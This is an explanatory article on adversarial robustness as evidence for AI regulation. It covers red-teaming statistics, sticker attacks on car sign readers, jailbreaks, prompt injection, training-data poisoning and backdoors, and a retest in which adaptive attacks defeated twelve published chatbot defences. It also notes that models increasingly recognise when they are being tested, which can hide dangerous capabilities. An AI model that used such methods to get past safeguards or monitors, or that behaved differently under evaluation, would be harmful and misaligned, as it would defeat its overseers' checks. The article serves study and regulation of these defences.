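# Adversarial robustness of deployed AI systems as evidence for risk evaluation and regulation

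## What adversarial robustness means and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps to acceptable behaviour when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The subject grew out of image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in speech recognition, malware detection, the cameras that cars use to read road signs, and chatbots used by millions of people. Robustness is therefore a matter of product safety as well as computer science. Someone has to decide whether a system that an attacker can break is fit for use, fit for use only under certain conditions, or should be withdrawn from the market, and test results are much of the evidence for that decision.

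The statement that a system "is robust" is too vague to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "robustness claim" for a statement that specifies the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and the pass mark. For example, an image classifier might have to stay above a stated accuracy when a tester adds a stated amount of random noise to the pictures. Passing that test is weak evidence that the classifier will work in fog, and weaker evidence that it will withstand someone who prints an image designed to fool it.

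### Accuracy, bad weather and capability

Accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right on ordinary inputs, so it describes average performance. Adversarial robustness describes performance in the worst case an attacker can bring about. A sign reader that is right 99.9% of the time on the road could still fail whenever a sign carries one particular sticker, if no sign had that sticker when accuracy was measured. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy.

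Robustness to natural change is a separate property. Cameras meet rain and dirt, and a model trained on one population meets another. In an example from Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine and the images come out in a slightly different form. Changes like these can do real damage, but fog does not go looking for the input on which a model is weakest, and past fog is a fair guide to future fog. An attacker searches, and keeps whatever works. (The EU's AI Act even uses separate words here: "robustness" mostly covers accidental faults, and deliberate attack comes under "cybersecurity".)

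Capability is what a system can do without safeguards. A language model that knows no virology is little help to a would-be bioterrorist, even if its refusals are easy to bypass. The developer of a more capable model has to rely on safeguards: refusal training, access limits, monitoring, account bans, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Robustness tests measure how well these safeguards withstand attack. How much a failure matters depends on uplift, which is what the attacker can do with the system beyond what other available tools already allow.

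### The attacker on paper

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they know, what access and budget they have, and what counts as success. A test result means little without one, because almost any system will withstand a single simple request but fail against an attacker with unlimited time and a copy of its parameters.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to examine the worst case and to include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

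The NIST taxonomy also sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's aim, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information. For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds another aim, which is to enable a misuse that the owner tried to prevent. Four kinds of attack matter most for what follows.

In what NIST calls an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. An input altered on purpose to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

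Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours on Twitter, because users had exploited the way it learned from conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to change what its continuously updated spam filter would let through.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they should block. The attacker is the user. Most jailbreaks work only for a narrow set of requests. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it more serious, because a person attempting something dangerous usually has more than one question.

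In prompt injection, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system acts on them. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, with no firm separation between the two.

### The worst permitted change

Training normally looks for parameters that make a model's average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the adversarial version by letting an attacker tamper with every example first:

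$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

- $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
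- $L$ is the loss, a score that grows as the model's answer gets more wrong.
- $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the threat model permits, for instance "no pixel may move by more than a small fixed amount".

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can cause, calculated separately for each input. The average of these worst-case losses is $\rho(\theta)$, and the outer minimum represents the developer's task of finding parameters $\theta$ that keep it low. Without $\delta$, $\rho(\theta)$ would be the ordinary expected loss.

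If $\rho(\theta)$ is close to zero, hardly any permitted change will fool the model, even among changes nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. A bright sticker covering a few pixels may still fool a model that resists faint changes to every pixel.

There is a more awkward problem, which is that for a large network nobody can normally compute the maximum. A tester runs the best attacks to hand and reports the worst loss they produce, and the true worst case may be worse still. Measured robustness therefore errs on the flattering side. It also moves with the threat model. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and 64% when the attacker had no direct access to it. (In 2017 these were good numbers.)

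Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that testing a model against every possible attack is computationally infeasible. Attacks built on one model often work on another, so a complete test would have to cover every substitute model an attacker might use to develop attacks. They recommend deliberately choosing a few substitutes, some similar to the target and some unlike it, and accepting that coverage will be partial.

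For chatbots, even defining $\mathcal{S}$ is hard, because the attacker can type anything and no natural distance metric separates permitted prompts from the rest. Testers therefore mostly use cruder measures of robustness.

### Success rates, effort and false alarms

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated threat model. It usually comes from red-teaming, testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is harder to interpret than it looks.

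Many published attack success rates measure the share of forbidden requests that were broken, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The tester attacks each request repeatedly and counts it as broken if any attempt gets through. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison on one of Meta's Llama 2 models in which a new method scored 89% and an older rival 31%, but the new method was given 392 tries at each request and the rival only one. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

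They then ran a test without a jailbreak. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes the answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored under 60%. The two studies used different judges to score the answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may just come from repeated attempts.

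Another weak point is the judge, a person or more often another language model, that decides whether each answer counts as a success. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. If its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the reported success rates could be 60% and 46%. A buyer would conclude that the second system was safer, although only the scoring differed. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten "political activities" prompts in a widely used set clearly broke the policy it was supposed to test.

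Effort to break is the expert time or money needed to find an attack that works reliably. It is often the more useful figure for judging risk, because an assessor can compare it with what a plausible attacker would spend. Vassilev and colleagues defend testing before release for much the same reason: it can close off enough routes to put a successful attack beyond the effort or skill of many would-be attackers. The measure is noisy, though, because it depends heavily on who was trying, and it can fall sharply once somebody publishes the method.

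Both measures need to be reported with a false positive rate, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or genuine users that a safeguard wrongly blocks. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day wrongly refuses ten thousand of them. Refusals on that scale pressure developers into loosening safeguards, so an attack success rate quoted without its false positive rate may describe a configuration that no company would keep running.

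### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts to break a system and every one fails. What have they learned?

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ passes about 1%, so the team can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on $p$. The "rule of three" is a shortcut that puts this bound at roughly $3/n$ when there are no events in $n$ trials. Drug safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a side effect's absence from the trial does not mean the drug is free of it.

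A 1% risk per patient might be tolerable for a mild side effect, but a 1% success rate per attack is more serious because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 200, that is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. So 300 tests without a successful attack cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that an attacker who makes 200 attempts in an afternoon would probably succeed, though the true $p$ may be far lower, or zero. Limiting that attacker's chance of success to 5% would require $p$ to be below about 0.026%, and demonstrating this with the same confidence would take about 11,700 attempts without a success.

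All of this assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, that the team's attempts resemble the attacker's, that the judge scores correctly and that the system does not change. A determined attacker breaks most of these assumptions. They read each refusal and adjust the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent and $p$ rises. They return to whichever prompt came closest to working, whereas a test set moves on to the next item. They may also practise on a similar model of their own, in which case the first attempt the defender sees is one that works.

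The 87% figure assumes that every request has the same chance of success, and the true figure can be higher or lower if the chances differ. If the 1% average comes from one request in a hundred that always succeeds and ninety-nine that never do, an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen request 200 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who knows which request works needs a single try. The spread of chances also matters in practice. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's answers, the average single-try success rate stayed near 20% over most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one. The 87% is therefore best read as a caution about what "no successes" can mean, not as a forecast.

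### Four cars and a stop sign

A model is the trained component of an AI system. The system people use also includes cameras, software, rules and filters, and an attack has to succeed against the whole system. Research mostly tests models, while product regulations such as the AI Act mostly concern systems. Traffic-sign recognition is the case where researchers have measured the difference in robustness between models and systems using products on sale.

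Laboratory researchers had known for years that printed patterns could stop a model from detecting a road sign, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars in general in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published "hiding" attacks, which use stickers to make a sign undetectable, and developed each on two openly available detection models because the carmakers' software is closed. They targeted stop signs and 25 mph signs, but not every car reads both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detection models, this made thirty combinations.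 The team tested each combination in three drives on a rooftop car park, in afternoon sun, at 5 mph. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

Every car read every sign it supported when the signs had no stickers. Once stickers were added, 28 of the 30 combinations failed on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against unfamiliar models. The other two combinations worked on all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one of them used a method whose inventors had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although it had worked against a commercial car in its inventors' own test.

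Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. This effect, which they call spatial memorization, makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Suppose the approach to a sign is divided into $m$ stretches, one clear detection in any stretch is enough to store the sign, and an attack works in each stretch independently with probability $x$. Hiding a real sign requires success in every stretch, which has probability $x^m$, while planting a fake one requires success in at least one, which has probability $1-(1-x)^m$. At $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%, though a conventional average over camera frames would score both attacks at 50%.

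Applied to laboratory measurements, the correction is severe. One hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6% even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. On unfamiliar models, the hiding attack from one paper came out at 12.4% and the fake-sign attack from the same paper at 64.2%, although the uncorrected scores had ranked hiding higher. (These are calculations from academic models; on the real cars the team tested only hiding.)

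Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the vulnerable car has it. Wang and colleagues present it as one potential major factor and leave the others open. The sample is also small. By the arithmetic above, no successes in three runs gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the attack success rate for any single combination, so the evidence lies mainly in the pattern across all thirty. The threat model was modest too, since it did not include an attacker who bought the same car and practised on it.

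Even so, a regulator who had relied on the published laboratory figures would have overestimated the danger to most of these cars and underestimated it for one car's stop-sign function. Errors in both directions are just as likely with chatbots. A safety classifier or an account ban can stop an attack that works against the model alone, and connecting the model to someone's email can allow attacks that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

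### What a decision-maker can do with the results

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should use such evidence to decide about a system. Approval is the most demanding use, because it needs a pass mark set before the results are known. It also cannot depend on proof that no attack exists. The NIST report cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. An approving body can reasonably ask instead how much an attack costs and how much harm it would cause.

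Conditions of use can be derived almost directly from the threat model. If a system was robust only against attackers with few queries and no access to its parameters, the matching conditions are a limit on queries and a ban on releasing the parameters. If prompt injection still works on an assistant that reads email, the assistant's owner can require a person to confirm every payment.

Deciding whether to withdraw a product requires the least statistical evidence. One reproducible success disproves a claim that safeguards block a given request, whatever the average success rate, and red-teamers often look for a single such example. Whether that example justifies withdrawal is harder to determine, because it depends on how much the output would help someone cause harm (uplift), how widely the method works, and whether it defeats the deployed system or only the underlying model.

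Monitoring is necessary because evidence of robustness becomes outdated. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a change in the incoming data, the model or the conditions of deployment can mean that an earlier assessment no longer describes the system, and that attackers' methods improve even when the system doesn't change. Logs of real attempts are also the only direct way to check whether the attacker assumed in the threat model resembles the people who attack the system.

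## How expert panels tied robustness to the evaluation of AI risk

In 2022 there were hardly any records of real attacks to check a threat model against. That July, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a cyber policy programme at Stanford held a workshop on attacks against AI systems. In the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reviewed the attack case studies that the US non-profit MITRE collects. They found only one real-world attack of a kind that researchers in the field studied, the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. To their knowledge, the US national database of software vulnerabilities had only one entry about a machine-learning model.

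Later expert bodies had more evidence, much of it about chatbots. Their reports support judging an AI system's risk by both what it can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack.

### Two American panels in 2023

The CSET workshop brought together company security staff and red-teamers, academics, lawyers and government officials. They were not reassured by the shortage of recorded attacks, because companies had no trusted forum for sharing incidents, many security teams lacked the expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and some companies may have preferred not to look. Most published research came from laboratories and concentrated on a few types of attack that might not be the most likely.

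The participants also saw that owners would handle weaknesses in AI differently from ordinary software bugs. A software company usually patches a bug, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, which is expensive, can reduce the model's performance and may not remove the weakness. So owners will often keep running a system with a known weakness and try to limit the damage, and somebody has to decide how much weakness is tolerable.

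Most participants wanted companies to share information about incidents, and regulators to set minimum security standards for AI. They also wanted government to provide test beds and audits, and cited as a model the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary US government test for face recognition developers. They opposed new anti-hacking laws for AI and thought it too early for comprehensive liability legislation. Existing law might cover some cases, though. Musser and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat a company's claim of robustness as deceptive if foreseeable weaknesses undermined it.

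The Air Force asked the second panel, a committee of the US National Academies, how to test systems that contain AI. A Defense Department directive of January 2023 already required evaluators to judge autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The committee's chapter on attacks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), found the research a poor basis for that judgement. Standard test datasets were inadequate for simulating attacks in the field, defences worked against known attacks but not new ones, and the effects of attacks on people and AI working together were poorly understood.

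The committee also found that published attacks assumed unimpeded access to the model, which the Air Force's ordinary security makes unlikely. This sits a little awkwardly with a warning in the same chapter that attacks developed on an accessible model can transfer to a protected one. (The road tests by Wang and colleagues, in which most transferred attacks failed on real cars but two worked every time, give some support to both.)

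The chapter recommended funding research on how much performance the Air Force would sacrifice for robustness, and extending "zero trust" security, which continually re-checks every user, device and data source, to all Air Force AI. It also suggested a useful way to test defenses against backdoors, a form of poisoning that stays dormant until the attacker supplies a trigger. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, but they can make the model fail with a simulated backdoor and see whether the monitoring system detects the failure. This tests whether the safeguard works when an attack on the model has already succeeded.

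### A report for governments

The *International AI Safety Report* has a much broader mandate, which is to provide the shared scientific account of advanced AI that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter "Key Updates" in between. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Its advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, but none from the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests safeguards, shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

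*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reports that attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, and that the rate had been falling slightly. It calls these attacks "prompt injection", but defines the term broadly enough to include jailbreaks.

The number of attempts matters here too. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate over ten attempts would mean a chance of about 6.7% per attempt, and an attacker who made fifty attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. The rates also come from a narrow base, since Anthropic published them using a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. That total shows how inventive attackers are, but without the number of attempts it does not show how robust any model is.

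The update also cites some evidence that breaking safeguards is getting easier relative to building them. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make the model misbehave when it receives particular prompts, and some research suggests that this number does not grow with the size of the model. An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data.

The full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out three months later and takes its attack success rates from the same study, so the two documents should not count as separate confirmations. It reports that since the first edition, developers have made progress in combining several safeguards and attacks have become harder, but attackers still succeed at a high rate and worst-case robustness has improved slowly.

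After the first edition, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become able to tell a test from real use more often, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. The second edition drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

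### Slices of cheese

Both documents present layered safeguards, or "defence-in-depth", as the main way to make up for the flaws in each safeguard. The update compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but something that gets through one will probably be stopped by the next. For example, a company might combine refusal training with safety classifiers and monitoring.

If each of three layers of defence misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three. But independence is a strong assumption. If half of each layer's misses are the same attacks, perhaps because all three layers work poorly in the same unfamiliar language, about 5% of attacks get through, fifty times as many. Attackers have good reason to look for these shared weaknesses, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each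 layer in turn defeated a multi-layer defence.

An evaluator therefore has to test the whole system against an adaptive attack, rather than test each layer separately and multiply the results. The attack should also be tried in several languages, because some researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in languages that were scarce in their training data.

### From capability to risk

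Companies link robustness to risk in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will manage the dangers of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the frameworks commonly start with a test of what the model can do without safeguards. If the model might cross a threshold, such as giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company adds safeguards. It then analyses the residual risk, often using red-teaming.

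The order makes sense, since safeguards matter only if there is a dangerous capability to guard. Where there is one, the capability result says little about the risk in use until somebody has tested the safeguards. A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in an attacker's chance of causing harm, once past the safeguards | 10 points | 1 point |
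| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Average rise in risk per attacker | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

A capability test would rank A as ten times more dangerous. In use, with the same number of attackers, B is five times worse.

Tests tend to understate both inputs to the calculation, the uplift a model gives and the share of attackers who get through. These errors multiply. If A's true uplift is twice what the test showed, and five times as many attackers get through, the risk is ten times the estimate. The average can also mislead when harm can spread from one successful attack. If a thousand people attack A, about ten get through, and one of them may publish the model's output. For a dangerous recipe, the chance that anyone succeeds may be a better measure than the average.

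The reasoning also fits misuse better than it fits the Air Force's problem. When an enemy fools a targeting system, the result can be terrible even if the system has no dangerous knowledge. The risk there depends on how much the system's owner relies on it.

### When the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor use, ban an account or require a classifier. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which trains a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but the update cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed it.

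In the table, publishing A's weights would raise the share of capable attackers who get past its safeguards from 1% to nearly 100%, and the risk per attacker from 0.1 points to almost 10. The safeguard test that made A look safe would then be irrelevant, and the developer could not undo the release because nobody can recall every copy.

A capability test of an open-weight model comes close to measuring its risk, provided that the tester first modifies the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did something like this before it released open-weight models in August 2025, and reported that versions it had retrained for harm stayed below its "high" capability threshold. Removing dangerous material from the data before training looks more promising than adding refusals afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that it can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining, though it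 may also remove some useful knowledge.

Defenders of open release can fairly argue that a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger "marginal risk". They say that it is hard to estimate and that small increases over a series of releases can add up to a large one.

Open models also weaken the case for relying on safeguards in closed ones. In late 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on general benchmarks. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, a well-defended closed model delays an attacker by some months, until an open model can be used instead. That may be long enough to prepare other defences, but testing the closed model's safeguards will not show when the delay will end. It could end sooner if someone steals the closed model's weights, since the thief could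 also remove the safeguards. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

### The UN panel, and the missing pass mark

A second international body reached similar conclusions in July 2026. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) is the first assessment by a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel rates closed-model developers' ability to limit misuse as the highest of any group but "currently insufficient", and open-weight developers' ability as "almost none". It also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, citing some that hijacked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. A comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

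The agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people are involved in both. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two of its other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own risk thresholds, while government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard, and concludes that without something similar for AI, assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio and colleagues likewise found no standardised external audits of the safety frameworks, and the update notes a shortage of shared metrics for comparing safeguards. A regulator with two companies' robustness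 results may therefore be unable to tell which product is safer.

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, and neither it nor its advisory panel endorses any particular regulation. The UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This restraint is reasonable because a panel with nominees from both China and the EU would struggle to agree on a law, and how much risk to accept is a political choice.

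Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including the risk that bad actors will retrain them, but they do not say how low the risk must be. The companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk either, unlike the rules for aviation and nuclear power. An attack success rate of 50% in ten attempts is worse than 5%, but none of these reports specifies the rate at which a regulator should refuse approval.

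## A retest of twelve published defences

A numerical limit on successful attacks would have been easy to meet on paper, because researchers who published defences for chatbots often reported that almost no attack got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve such defences again and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

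Some of the twelve defences target jailbreaks and others prompt injection. They take four approaches:

| Approach | Idea | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model on the user's task or tell it to refuse harm | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
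| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A check the attacker does not know about detects a hijacked model | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for MELON comes from tests on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team bypassed Data Sentinel every time, and the figure for Data Sentinel shows how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task.

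The earlier results were very different. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2%, and Data Sentinel's inventors found that it missed almost no attacks. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

### Programs and people on the attack

The automated attacks all ran as a loop. A program proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the response and used the score to propose something better. In one version, a language model wrote and revised the attacks, with up to 800 queries for each task. In another, the team trained the attacking model by rewarding it for progress. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it. They checked the successes by hand, because an attacking program can learn to earn a high score without beating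 the defence.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the people collectively succeeded on all 29 and the program on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

### Why the first results were too good

Most of the original tests used previously published attacks. A fixed set like this tests only whether a defence blocks old attacks, and sometimes it doesn't test even that, because the attacks fail without a defence. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so any filter placed in front of that model would have scored perfectly against them. The search program succeeded against the same undefended model on 75% of tasks.

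The undefended rate also matters when interpreting the retest. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search program's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%, so both gave some protection on that model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would overcome both. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 72% to 54% on GPT-5 Mini and from 74% to 39% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

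In the original tests, the attackers often knew nothing about the defence. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system works, because design secrets tend to leak. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full details. Secrecy helped a little, but not nearly enough to support the original claim.

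Averages can also hide the worst case. In the competition, only 0.4% of submissions beat MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% without it. Even a rate that low leaves a risk, because a single working attack can be copied. The drop does suggest that MELON raised the effort needed to break the model, from about nine submissions per success to about 250. But success rates in the competition are a poor measure of effort. On another Gemini model, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, presumably because the two challenges drew different people and different amounts of effort.

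Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and tested only whether each defence could be beaten. Their results therefore refute the claims of near-perfect robustness but do not establish how much each defence would slow a real attacker. When the search program succeeded, it was usually quick, with the median number of queries ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence.

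A regulator cannot apply a standard correction to old figures, because the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks differs between models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on several defences for two small models. On one model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On the other, the gap was 11.5 points.

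Adaptive tests can also fail because the attack has no signal to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports that this happened with an adaptive attack that never succeeded against most of the defended models. The paper rightly does not treat the result as evidence of robustness, though other papers probably would not all do the same.

### What image recognition had already learned

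Similar failures had occurred earlier in image recognition. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts a 2018 study that broke seven defences from a single leading conference. A common fault was gradient masking, which hides the slope that an attack program follows but leaves the model's underlying weakness in place.

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein responded with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, so that poorly chosen settings could no longer make a defence look stronger than it was. They re-evaluated more than 50 models and found lower robustness than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then made AutoAttack its routine test.

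A leaderboard makes scores comparable, but it is still a fixed test of one kind of change. Talluri's Auto-ART, a testing program released in April 2026, tried other kinds on ten RobustBench models that classify the small CIFAR10 pictures. The leaderboard score limits how far any single pixel value may move. Auto-ART also used limits on the total change across the picture, among others. Averaged over the different kinds of change, accuracy under attack was 12.3 points below the single-limit score, and under the worst kind it was 23.5 points below. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 23.5 as the gap between the average and the worst case, which was 11.2.)

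This is one independent researcher's test of ten models, and the size of the drop depends on how loose each limit is. But a drop is believable, because an earlier benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack found that the models did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

### A guarantee for small changes

The alternative to testing is certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the system's answer. For large image classifiers the best-known method is randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that it can give without further assumptions about the classifier. It works as follows:

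1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each one. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate $p$, a cautious lower estimate of the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
4. If $p$ is more than one half, calculate the certified radius:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

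Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. No change smaller than $R$ can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all 300 noisy copies of a picture are classified as "stop sign". By the same arithmetic as for 300 failed attacks, $p$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16. Within that radius, an attacker could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift a thousand of them by about 9 steps out of 255.

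This works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the shifted cloud mostly overlaps the original. Cohen and colleagues calculated the most votes any classifier could lose in the shift. After a change of size $d$, the label keeps a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. In the example, a change of size 1 leaves at least 63% of the votes. The guarantee ends at a change of size 1.16, where the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

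Three hundred clean results are much stronger evidence here than in red-teaming, because the tester draws the noise at random, which makes the trials independent, and the theorem accounts for the attacker's freedom to choose.

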